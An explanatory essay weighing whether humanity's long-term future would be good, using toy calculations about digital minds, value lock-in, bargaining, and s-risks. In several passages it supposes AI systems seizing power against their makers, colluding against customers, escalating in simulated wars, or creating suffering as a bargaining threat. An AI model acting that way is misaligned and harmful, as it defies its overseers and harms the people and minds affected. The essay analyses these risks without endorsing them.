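Suppose a civilisation uses two joules on hedonium for every joule on dolorium. If a joule of hedonium produces as much pleasure as a joule of dolorium produces pain, the net value is 2 − 1 = +1. If dolorium produces three times as much pain per joule as hedonium produces pleasure, the net value is 2 − 3 = −1. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness gets 2 − 10 = −8 even with equal efficiency. So equal efficiency would support optimism about the future, but it would not settle whether the future is good.

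### How a small change reverses the sign

Suppose 99 per cent of future minds are digital, and the other 1 per cent are biological with an average welfare of +0.5. The average over all minds is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × d, where d is the average welfare of the digital minds.

| Average digital welfare (d) | Average over all minds |
|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.104 |
| +0.01 | +0.015 |
| −0.01 | −0.005 |
| −0.1 | −0.094 |

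With 10⁴⁴ minds, moving d from +0.01 to −0.01 turns the future from a gain worth 1.5 × 10⁴² fully happy lives into a loss worth about 5 × 10⁴¹, even though the biological minds are as happy as before.

Doubt about whether digital minds can feel reduces their expected contribution, but does not change its direction. If they would have an average welfare of −0.1, the expected total stays negative unless the probability that they feel is below about 5 per cent. With ten thousand digital minds for each biological one, the probability would have to be below 1 in 2,000. The same reasoning helps the optimist if d is positive. (AI systems that displaced humanity might create digital minds too, in which case W needs the same calculation.)

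### A future that feels nothing

People could also make the opposite mistake and fill the future with systems that feel nothing. Suppose ten billion people with an average welfare of +0.5 copy their minds into computers and give up their bodies. If the copies feel as the people did, the total welfare is still 5 billion. If they feel nothing, it is zero, however inventive their civilisation looks. Nobody could find out by asking the copies, because they would give the same answers either way.

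On the total symmetric view, that outcome would be as bad as an extinction that left nothing behind. On a suffering-focused view, it could be better than an ordinary future, since nobody in it would suffer.

Unfeeling machines do no such damage if they exist alongside beings who feel. According to *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that current systems are not conscious and that developers should not build ones that are. If every developer followed that advice permanently, and could tell which designs to avoid, there would be no digital suffering or happiness. The value of the future would then depend on the people and animals in it, and on how many of them could live alongside the machines.

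## Judging what those who control the future will want

Animals and digital minds rarely choose their own circumstances. Whether a hen lives in a cage or a simulated mind suffers depends on what more powerful beings want and whether they notice. To estimate H, we therefore need a view about the values of whoever ends up in control, which might be our descendants, digital copies of people or AI systems.

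### The argument for optimism

Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their main argument for a good future on the observations that powerful beings shape the world to suit themselves and that hardly anybody wants what we would find most horrible. They distinguish self-regarding preferences, which concern how things affect oneself, from other-regarding ones, which a person would still have even if the outcome never affected them. Other-regarding preferences need not be kind. A soldier who wants his enemies dead so that his side can win has a self-regarding preference, but if he hates them so much that he would want them to suffer even if it never affected him, that preference is other-regarding.

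The argument compares what future agents will want for others with what we would want after ideal moral reflection. The two are parallel if future agents value what we would value, anti-parallel if they value exactly what we would abhor, and orthogonal if they value things we would be indifferent to.

1. Future agents will have much more powerful tools than we have, so their preferences will largely determine what the world contains.
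2. A considerable share of those preferences will be other-regarding.
3. Agents who reflect on morality will have more knowledge, intelligence and time for it than we do. Their conclusions should be closer to our own reflected preferences than to the opposite.
4. Agents who don't reflect, or whose values drift, will probably want something unrelated to our values. An AI system that wants only to make paperclips has no particular dislike of flourishing life, just as people have no particular dislike of paperclips.
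5. Future agents will therefore put more resources into things we would value than into things we would abhor.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks the goodness of a world depends mostly on how much deliberate effort goes into making it good, even when that effort is a small part of everything that happens. If so, even a little benevolence could be enough. He also expects altruistic values to have much more influence in the future than they have now.

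Brauner and Grosse-Holz then ask how these preferences would affect the welfare of the powerful and the powerless, taking each group separately. Powerful agents should do well, because they can use their tools to get what they want for themselves. They would harm one another mainly by failing to coordinate, but a civilisation that survives long enough to settle space is probably good at coordination.

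The powerless may far outnumber the powerful. They would include animals and any digital minds that others create as tools. If their owners are indifferent to them, their welfare will depend on what their work involves, and could be good or bad. But some agents may deliberately run hedonium or dolorium. Either could produce far more feeling per unit of energy than a human body, which uses only about a fifth of its energy on the brain and a small part of that on its best moments. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far more hedonium than dolorium, because altruism is more common than sadism. Most people would prefer all humans and animals to be happy, other things being equal, and few want suffering in general. The powerless might then do well on balance even if most of the powerful ignored them.

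This argument requires the good futures to contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, so it can hold even if most futures aren't good. The requirement is plausible if people aim at value in the good futures and nobody aims at disvalue in most of the bad ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space would be good on most welfare-based views, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

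### Harm that nobody intends

Factory farms exist because people like meat, not because they want animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this, and add that slavery and most wars also did more harm to the victims than good to the people who profited. People with orthogonal preferences can also end up on opposite sides in practice. For example, a conservationist doesn't want frogs to starve, but will still oppose draining the marsh where they starve.

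An example shows how much harm would defeat the argument. Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 units of resources and spends 40 on creating happy minds, 1 on creating miserable ones and 959 on everything else. (Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume the same 40 to 1 ratio of altruistic to anti-altruistic spending in a rough estimate of how future agents might treat beings that already exist elsewhere.) If each unit spent on creating minds produces 100 units of happiness or suffering, the net result is 4,000 − 100 = 3,900 units of happiness. The other 959 units of resources would cancel this if each caused slightly more than 4 units of suffering as a by-product, which is about 4 per cent of the suffering produced by a unit spent on creating miserable minds.

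Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness values the deliberate spending at 4,000 − 1,000 = +3,000, which a by-product of about 0.3 per unit would cancel. If the civilisation spends 4 units on misery instead of 1, this person values the deliberate spending at zero, and any net suffering elsewhere makes the future bad.

The amount of suffering that ordinary activity causes matters at least as much as the rarity of sadism, and nobody has a good estimate of that amount for a civilisation that runs on digital minds.

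### Which values spread

Competition could also weaken step 2. Altruism probably evolved as a rough rule, because helping others in small groups of relatives often spread one's own genes and nobody could calculate when it would. Agents who can make that calculation may cooperate only when it benefits them, and they might gradually displace agents who help others even when it doesn't.

Christiano replies that selection favours patience rather than selfishness. An altruist who cares about the distant future has good reason to save, gather power and resist ruthless rivals in the meantime. Suppose altruists own 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest everything at 5 per cent a year, while everybody else consumes enough that their wealth grows at only 2 per cent. After 200 years the altruists own about three quarters of all wealth. Carl Shulman adds that altruists would settle space only slightly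 more slowly than rivals who care about nothing but expansion.

But patient people aren't necessarily kind. A ruler who wants a shrine to himself on every planet can save for centuries too. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make the long-term future go well, includes this objection. It also includes the objection that people may make the most important decisions before patient investors have grown rich. Brian Tomasik accepts Christiano's reasoning but gives it little weight, because humane values have only mild influence today and it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future.

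### Whether good is harder to make than bad

Many people think that a good world needs several things at once, such as happiness, freedom, friendship and variety, and that losing any one of them ruins most of the value. This view, known as the complexity of value, explains why many people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that simulated perfect happiness. Suffering alone, however, seems to be enough to make a world very bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a world of intense, mindless pleasure would be good but not very good, whereas a world of nothing but intense pain would be very bad.

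This creates a problem for the optimist, because futures that fall short of the ideal might contain simple suffering without much complex value. Suppose a future must meet five conditions to be ideal, and has an independent 50 per cent chance of meeting each. Only one future in 32 meets all five. If such a future is worth +100 and every other future is worth −4, the average is 100/32 − 4 × 31/32, or −0.75, which is worse than nothing even though the ideal futures are 25 times as good as the others are bad.

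The result depends on the numbers, and especially on the assumption that the five conditions are independent. A society wise enough to protect freedom is probably more likely to protect friendship too. If one future in ten meets all five conditions, the average rises to +6.4. A hedonist can also reject the argument, since under hedonism pleasure needs no more ingredients than pain. For everyone else, the complexity of value makes it harder to be confident that H is positive.

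### Whether moral concern keeps widening

Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, recognised human rights and reduced discrimination by sex and race. Philosophers often describe this as an expanding moral circle. If the circle keeps expanding, it may include animals and digital minds.

Survey data give some support. According to Forethought, the World Values Survey shows that as countries industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work, their people shift from traditional towards secular values, and from a focus on survival towards self-expression. Most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. However, Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) suggests that countries' values are becoming less alike.

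There is less evidence that the circle is expanding to include animals. Most people around the world express concern for farmed animals, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that indirect questioning suggests real concern may be much lower. They found little hard evidence that the circle is expanding in general, and they cite a list of cases in which it seems to have narrowed. People's behaviour is more discouraging than their stated opinions. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

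Wealth doesn't seem to make people much more generous either. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. So far, very rich people have barely shifted from buying things for themselves to helping others, though one might expect them to run out of things to buy.

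It is also hard to know what caused past progress. Liberal values may have spread because industrial economies reward them, in which case they could decline once machines do most of the work. Or they may have spread because particular countries industrialised first and won particular wars. Since we judge history by modern values, it naturally appears to have moved towards them.

The most serious difficulty is that many excluded groups won their rights by protesting, striking and persuading. Chickens can't do any of this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. History therefore supports optimism mainly about beings who can speak for themselves, and they may be a small minority in the far future.

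### How narrow the target may be

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even if moral concern widens and people achieve peace, freedom and abundance, the future could be worth only a small fraction of what was possible. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future has at least half that value, and a "eutopia", or near-best future, has at least 90 per cent of it.

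These fractions are based on gambles between extinction, which counts as 0, and a best feasible future, which counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for sure is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two outcomes.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily in a restored natural world, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with very little suffering among animals or digital beings. Many people would consider this close to perfect, but it could fall far short of the best feasible future. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the value of that future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The utopia's inhabitants might also be mistaken about what makes a life go well. They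 could fill the future with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship matter more, or pursue achievement when only bliss matters.

To show how a single flaw can greatly reduce a future's value, Moorhouse and MacAskill model that value as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Fewer than 2 per cent of futures are worth even half as much as the latter.

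*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an online commentary, criticises this model for leaving out futures of negative value. The omission matters a great deal for the sign of H. If just one of the five factors can fall anywhere between −1 and +1 instead, half of all futures are worse than nothing and the average is exactly zero. (A product is also an odd way to represent bad futures, since two negative factors would make a positive one.)

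Someone could avoid the problem of scale by holding that a civilisation can add only so much good. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most such views are demanding in another way. Suppose n star systems of flourishing are worth n/(n + 1), so that one is worth 0.5 and a billion are worth almost 1. If we count suffering separately by the same rule, one star system of misery takes away 0.5, even in a civilisation with a billion flourishing ones. If instead the badness of suffering has no limit and each miserable system takes away 0.5, three of them make the future worse than extinction. Subtracting the suffering before applying the limit avoids this result, but then one extra flourishing system could take a galaxy evenly balanced between joy and misery from worthless to mostly great.

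A future far below the best can still be very good. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best would be barren or hollow. Our world with the pain removed might be worth less than that. The sign of H depends on whether the future is better than nothing, and a narrow target does not by itself make the future worse than nothing.

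### Whether agreement or trade could reach the target

People might reach a narrow moral target if enough of them aim at it, just as engineers learned to build aircraft even though hardly any arrangement of metal can fly. Forethought thinks it unlikely that most people would come to agree on what is good and want to bring it about.

People already agree in wanting health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. Their ultimate goals differ, and better technology could let them pursue those goals directly. Hardly anyone has reflected on their ultimate goals for long, so even where people's views are similar now, that tells us little about whether they would still be similar after much more reflection.

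If there are objective moral truths, people who discover them may find them too strange or too demanding to act on. If there are none, nothing ensures that different people will reach the same conclusions on reflection. Even two people who became classical utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently.

Trade looks more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Similarly, a group that values bliss and one that values wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

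Trade works less well when both groups want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, because each galaxy one group gains is one the other loses. A small ruling elite might not include anyone with the right values, and a majority might ban what a minority values most. Groups might also threaten to create suffering to extract concessions, and carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the value gained from trade.

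According to Forethought, MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to close to 10 per cent, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it shows that someone can expect humanity to miss nearly all the possible value and still think survival is good.

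### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

Perhaps we don't need to know whether settling space would be good. Bostrom and MacAskill have both argued that survival has option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. If humanity survives, our successors can study the question and decide not to expand, but nobody can reverse extinction.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from Rozendal's thesis, gives the same reply as Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Successors will use the option well only if they are able and willing to change course for moral reasons. But a civilisation that is wise, altruistic and well coordinated would probably have a good future anyway. The futures most worth avoiding are those whose rulers are indifferent or malicious, and such rulers would not change course.

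Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented numbers. They suppose a 50 per cent chance that good rulers will control the future and a 50 per cent chance that indifferent ones will. In either case, there is a 50 per cent chance that ideal reflection would favour a suffering-focused view and a 50 per cent chance that it would favour a balanced one. Good rulers discover which view is right and act on it.

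| Who rules | View favoured on reflection | What they do | Value | Value if they had to expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rulers | Balanced | Expand | +100 | +100 |
| Good rulers | Suffering-focused | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Indifferent rulers | Balanced | Expand | −5 | −5 |
| Indifferent rulers | Suffering-focused | Expand | −100 | −100 |

With the option not to expand, the branch with good rulers is worth an average of +50, compared with +45 if they had to expand. The branch with indifferent rulers is worth −52.5 in both cases because they wouldn't use the option. The option therefore raises the expected value of survival by 2.5, from −3.75 to −1.25. If indifferent rulers also held back whenever expansion would be bad, the expected value would be +25, so nearly all of the potential benefit is in their branch.

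With these numbers, the option changes whether survival is good or bad only if the chance of good rulers is between about 51 and 54 per cent. Survival is bad below that range and good above it, with or without the option.

The tree leaves out rulers who mean well but are badly mistaken. People who love nature might plan to spread wildlife to other planets, then learn that most of the animals would suffer and cancel the plan. More futures of this kind would make the option more valuable. In another model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the value of the future a 90 per cent range from −0.9 to +0.9 and found that the option was worth 0.07. That gain is modest, but it could decide the question for someone who thinks the good and bad in the future are almost equal.

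### Whether values will become locked in

Successors can use the option only if their values can still change. Lock-in happens when events make it very likely that a particular set of values will guide the long-term future. The obvious reason to doubt that lock-in will happen soon is that no regime or creed has ever controlled the future for long. Rulers die, their children disagree with them, and foreign rivals and new inventions disrupt their plans.

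Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how technology might remove each of these sources of change. A dominant government could have its constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The government could store copies of the original AGI in many places and use them to check that later versions had not drifted. Digital rulers would not age. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Rulers could also design the next generation to agree with them, which would make secret police unnecessary.

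This doesn't require one dominant power. Rival countries could use similar systems to enforce permanent treaties, or individuals could alter their own minds so that no evidence would ever weaken their faith. Even a brief period of control might be enough. A government that secured its position for a few decades could use that time to develop ways to secure it for much longer. MacAskill (2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*.

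These scenarios require AI systems that reliably keep the goals their makers give them, and nobody has shown how to build such systems. They also require rulers who want to fix their values permanently and face no rival strong enough to stop them. Forethought estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through changes other than extinction or an AI takeover, but it does not claim that lock-in is certain.

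Lock-in could be good or bad. Suppose a humane civilisation has a 2 per cent chance per century of permanently losing its values. It would have only a 13 per cent chance of keeping them for 100 centuries, so locking them in early would protect a great deal. But if people had locked in their values in 1700, they would have made slavery permanent, and a society that did so today might do the same for factory farming. In the decision tree, locking in a plan to expand before anyone has studied the question would leave good rulers no choice and return the expected value of survival to −3.75.

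## Judging what competition between AI systems changes

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for optimism from the premise that future agents' preferences will largely determine what the world contains. Competition could make that premise false. If several powers with advanced AI compete, each may have to do things that none of them wants, because any that refuses will fall behind.

Avoiding extinction could therefore lead to two kinds of future. In a multipolar future, several independent powers or AI systems share control and none can dictate to the rest. In a single-power future, one government, group or AI system controls the outcome. H is an average over both, and the same values could produce a good future in one and a bad future in the other.

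### How competition wears values away

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

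Digital minds could evolve much faster, since they would be easy to copy and modify. Suppose two lineages of digital workers start with equal numbers, and one spends a tenth of its income on things it enjoys instead of copying itself. It makes nine copies for every ten its rival makes. After 50 rounds of copying, its share of the population has fallen from half to about half a per cent.

Assadi suggests that competition might give digital workers better focus, more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming. The sign of H depends heavily on whether competition favors joy or fear. Competition might fill the future with contented workers if joy motivates at least as well as fear, or with frightened ones if fear works slightly better. In a more extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete.

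An evolutionary future could be good, since competition largely produced the present world, which contains many good things. But success in competition differs from moral value, and the two are unlikely to always coincide.

Modern societies can keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, people are now far richer than they need to be to survive, but if resources can yield only so much wealth, growth must eventually stop and population may catch up. Second, rapid technological change leaves little time for competition to eliminate disadvantageous practices, but there will be enough time if technology stops improving.

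Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so great that a society can safely ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three fail, it is at least as likely as all three failing. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance of success, assuming the others have failed, gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, before allowing for extinction or an AI takeover. To get below 1 per cent, they would have to give each almost an 80 per cent chance.

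The patient altruists of the previous section plan to match their rivals now and spend on their values later, which works only if they eventually become safe enough from attack to stop competing. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, but nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage before then.

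### Why rational parties may still fight

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys how groups of AI systems can go wrong. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and systems with different goals may fail to cooperate and end up in conflict. Systems may also cooperate when people want them to compete, as when pricing programs collude against customers. Conflict between systems with different goals looks like the most serious of these failures for the value of the far future.

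Wars are puzzling because they destroy things that the two sides could have shared. Suppose powers A and B dispute 100 star systems, and the winner of a war would take them all. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10 systems by fighting, and both know that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 systems from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 systems to war. The political scientist James Fearon, on whose work Assadi draws, explained why rational parties may fight anyway.

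**Private information.** Suppose B thinks there is a one in four chance that A has a secret weapon. With the weapon, A would win 90 per cent of the time, so war would be worth 80 to A and nothing to B. Without it, A would win half the time, and war would be worth 40 to each. B has to make A a final offer. Offering 80 systems ensures peace but leaves B with 20. If B offers just over 40, A accepts if it doesn't have the weapon, which leaves B with almost 60, and fights if it does, which leaves B with nothing. The low offer is worth about 0.75 × 60 = 45 to B on average, which is more than 20, so B makes it and accepts a one in four chance of war.

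A can't avoid this by announcing that it has the weapon, since it would say the same if it didn't. Demonstrating the weapon might show B how to defend against it. Assadi notes that the United States has a similar problem, because proving that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike might make them easier to destroy.

**Inability to commit.** Suppose there is no secret weapon, and the two sides agree on a division of 60 to 40. With 60 systems, A's chance of winning a war over all 100 rises to 80 per cent. War is now worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to B, so A can demand another 30 systems. B can foresee this. A might sincerely promise to stop at 60, but nobody can make it keep the promise, so B does better by fighting at once, when war is still worth 30 to it.

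**Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. If A takes the whole prize, B gets nothing and would rather fight. A lottery that gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better than war for both. But the lottery also requires both sides to commit to accepting the result.

These calculations include only what the two powers care about. Suppose the 100 systems are worth +100 in peace, and the war would also cause 400 units of suffering among digital minds that neither side cares about. With a one-in-four chance of war, the expected total is 100 − 0.25 × (20 + 400) = −5. B would still make the same offer, because B doesn't care about the suffering.

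### Threats and early commitments

The ability to make binding promises would solve some of these problems, but it would also let parties bind themselves to demands. Suppose two AI systems of equal strength are dividing 100 star systems, and war is worth 40 to each. If neither commits in advance, each gets 50. If one irrevocably commits to taking 55, the other does best to accept 45. But if both commit before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 110 and they fight. In equilibrium, each commits half the time, and they go to war in a quarter of cases.

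AI systems could also fight because they have different ideas of fairness. One might expect an equal split, while another expects a share proportional to its investment. DiGiovanni warns that laboratories that train systems separately could give them incompatible standards of fairness. He also points out that AI systems may create suffering as a tactic even if none of them wants it for its own sake.

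A threat to create suffering works best against a system that cares about suffering, so an indifferent rival could exploit a compassionate system in bargaining. The compassionate system could commit never to give in, much as governments refuse to negotiate with terrorists. That deters threats if the rival learns of the commitment before it commits to carrying out a threat. If the rival commits first, refusing to give in leads to the suffering that the compassionate system wanted to prevent.

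DiGiovanni describes a possible remedy called a surrogate goal. Developers could train an AI system to object to something harmless, such as storing a particular meaningless file, as strongly as its operator objects to torture. Someone who wanted to threaten the system could then threaten to store the file instead, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. This works only if others believe the system has the goal and if the goal doesn't make the system easier to extort.

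### Whether AI systems would bargain better

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid nearly all such conflicts, because the systems could show each other their code, prove what they would do and modify themselves to keep their promises. Cryptography might let a power keep the locations of its weapons secret and still prove that they would survive an attack. Rivals might also put large deposits in escrow or jointly build robots to enforce a treaty.

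Assadi isn't convinced by the case for near-perfect coordination. If advanced systems resemble today's neural networks, reading their code may reveal little about what they will do. Inspectors can miss deception even in ordinary code. In 2015, a programming competition asked entrants to write software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked harmless but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead.

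Hammond and colleagues accept that AI could help people find compromises, monitor agreements and mediate disputes, but they add that systems able to solve human conflicts may have more complicated conflicts of their own, just as adults can stop children fighting and still fight each other. Better technology helps with both honesty and deception, and it is hard to see why it would help honesty much more.

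### One power or many

Dividing power among many rulers protects the future from a single tyrant or mistake. Suppose each ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being terrible. With one ruler, the whole future has a 10 per cent chance of being terrible. With ten independent rulers who each control a tenth of it, that chance falls to one in ten billion.

However, the chance that at least one of the ten is terrible is about 65 per cent, and the expected share of the future under terrible rule is 10 per cent in both cases. If we simply add up welfare, division is therefore no improvement in itself. Any gain must come from how the powers affect one another. They can trade, as the previous section described, and people under a bad government can see that others live better. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would face no such comparison and could stagnate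 without falling behind anyone.

A single power could prevent wars, enforce promises and ban practices that competition would otherwise force on everyone. It would also end threats between rival powers. Its value would depend partly on how it came about. If countries gradually gave authority to shared institutions, many different interests would probably have some influence. If one group seized control, that group would decide nearly everything according to its own values, and its members might not be representative of humanity. DiGiovanni cites evidence that sadism tends to accompany narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, which suggests that cruel people may be unusually inclined to seek power.

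Advanced AI could make such a seizure easier. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take one country from 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. The winner might be an AI system acting against its makers' wishes. But several countries might accelerate together, and a much poorer country can still resist a rich one if it has the right weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

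Independent parties can sometimes solve these problems without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day and enforced the rules themselves. But a few neighbours who can see each other cheating can coordinate much more easily than powers separated by light years.

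### What experiments show

Researchers have tested how AI systems behave together, but only on a small scale. Hammond and colleagues report two experiments from 2024. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on sharing a fishing lake, a pasture and a limited capacity for industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54 per cent of cases. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of eight simulated nations. All five models escalated in some form, and arms races developed even when the starting conditions were neutral and peaceful options were available.

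More encouragingly, *CoopEval* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that earlier language models were more forgiving and less inclined to retaliate than humans in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by betraying the other.

*CoopEval* itself examines mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language-model agents in four games:

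- the prisoner's dilemma
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a sum and gain by slightly undercutting the other
- the trust game, in which one player hands over money that grows, and the other decides how much to return
- the public goods game, in which everybody benefits from a shared pot but each player would rather let the others pay.

Such tests are still rare. *CoopEval* found only two benchmarks for multi-agent systems among the hundreds that three public leaderboards were tracking in April 2026.

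AI assistants that are forgiving in a laboratory game may not stay that way when their users compete. If a less forgiving assistant gets its owner a better deal, customers will prefer it, and developers will supply it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, that assistants serving their own users well can produce poor results together, and that competition may push them towards more aggressive behaviour.

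Language models were forgiving in one game and escalated in another, which shows that cooperation between AI systems isn't automatic and depends heavily on the setting. But these experiments are weak evidence about how civilisations in space would behave. The models in the 2024 experiments are already far behind current ones, and they were trained on human writing, which includes many descriptions of wars and bargaining games. They also played for simulated stakes over short periods, in settings such as a fishing village, whereas powers in space might compete for millions of years, wait decades for a reply and redesign their own motives.

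### Why aligning each system is not enough

Suppose developers solve the alignment problem, so that every AI system does what its operator wants. Hammond and colleagues point out that these systems can still come into conflict if their operators' interests diverge. Each system might make threats and fight wars on its operator's behalf. DiGiovanni adds that better alignment could also help a malicious operator, who would otherwise risk losing control of the system.

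Suppose every system is aligned, and a multipolar future is worth +60 if agreements between the powers hold and −40 if they break down. H is then positive only if agreements have more than a 40 per cent chance of holding. At 30 per cent, H is 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −10, even though alignment has succeeded.

The sign of H − W still depends on what would replace humanity. If space stayed empty, H − W would be −10. But if several misaligned AI systems replaced humanity, they might fight one another too. Suppose their agreements also have a 30 per cent chance of holding, and their future is worth 0 if the agreements hold and −100 if they break down. Then W is −70 and H − W is +60, because the risk of conflict is the same whether or not humanity is replaced and so cancels out.

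## Estimating the worst futures

The −100 for a breakdown between AI systems was an invented figure. It matters a great deal how bad the worst futures could be and how likely they are, because a few terrible outcomes can make H negative even if most futures are good.

### Kinds of s-risk

DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by what causes the suffering, using a typology from the researcher Tobias Baumann.

In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of something else that powerful agents want. A civilisation spread across many galaxies would need an enormous amount of computation, and its rulers might force astronomical numbers of digital minds to do it. Slaveholders similarly wanted mostly cheap labour, and they tolerated the misery because they gave their victims little or no moral weight.

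An agential s-risk is one that somebody brings about on purpose. A dictator with permanent control might punish digital copies of his enemies for thousands of years, both out of hatred and to frighten everyone else. Suffering that an AI system creates to carry out a threat also counts, even if the system would rather not have done it.

A natural s-risk arises without anyone's intervention. Billions of planets in the Milky Way may be able to sustain life, and animals on some of them may be starving now. A civilisation able to help them might not do so, because it doesn't care, prefers to leave nature alone, or fears making things worse. Human survival would not cause this suffering, and it might give the animals their best chance of rescue. But a civilisation that could reach those planets could also cause incidental and agential s-risks.

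An s-risk is defined by how much suffering the future would contain, regardless of what else is in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's example is a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. With ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, that future would still be superb on the total symmetric view. So an s-risk can be quite likely without making survival worse than extinction.

### When a small probability decides the sign

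Suppose the best future open to humanity is worth +1, the worst is worth −k, and every other outcome, including extinction, is worth 0. If the best future has probability b and the worst has probability w, then survival is worth

b − kw,

which is negative once w exceeds b/k.

We need a value for b. In Aird's (2020) database of risk estimates, Toby Ord puts the chance that humanity eventually achieves something close to the best future at about one in two. That is one philosopher's guess, and a pessimist might say 5 per cent.

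| k | Break-even chance of the worst future if b is 50% | Break-even chance if b is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.005% |

If k is 1, survival is a bad bet only when the worst future is likelier than the best. If k is 1,000, even someone as hopeful as Ord should think survival bad once the worst future has more than one chance in two thousand. (If W is −0.1 instead of 0, the break-even chance with k at 10 and b at 50 per cent rises from 5 to 6 per cent.)

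We can calculate k by multiplying three ratios: the resources spent on suffering in the worst future relative to those spent on happiness in the best, the suffering a unit of resources produces relative to the happiness it could produce, and the moral weight of suffering relative to that of happiness. If pain and pleasure take equal energy and suffering has a weight of 10, an AI system that devotes all its resources to creating suffering gives a k of 10. A civilisation that uses 1 per cent of its resources to run miserable workers, and produces nothing good or bad with the rest, gives a k of 0.1. With a weight of 1,000, the two values are 1,000 and 10. A tyranny that never leaves Earth has a tiny k under either weight, however cruel it is, because the best future would spread across galaxies.

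The most extreme future does not necessarily lower H the most. With a weight of 10, a 20 per cent chance of the civilisation with miserable workers lowers H by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A 0.1 per cent chance of the AI system that devotes everything to suffering lowers it by 0.001 × 10 = 0.01.

### What researchers have estimated

Aird's database contains dozens of percentages for extinction and other existential catastrophes. Researchers who write about s-risks mostly describe the probabilities in words.

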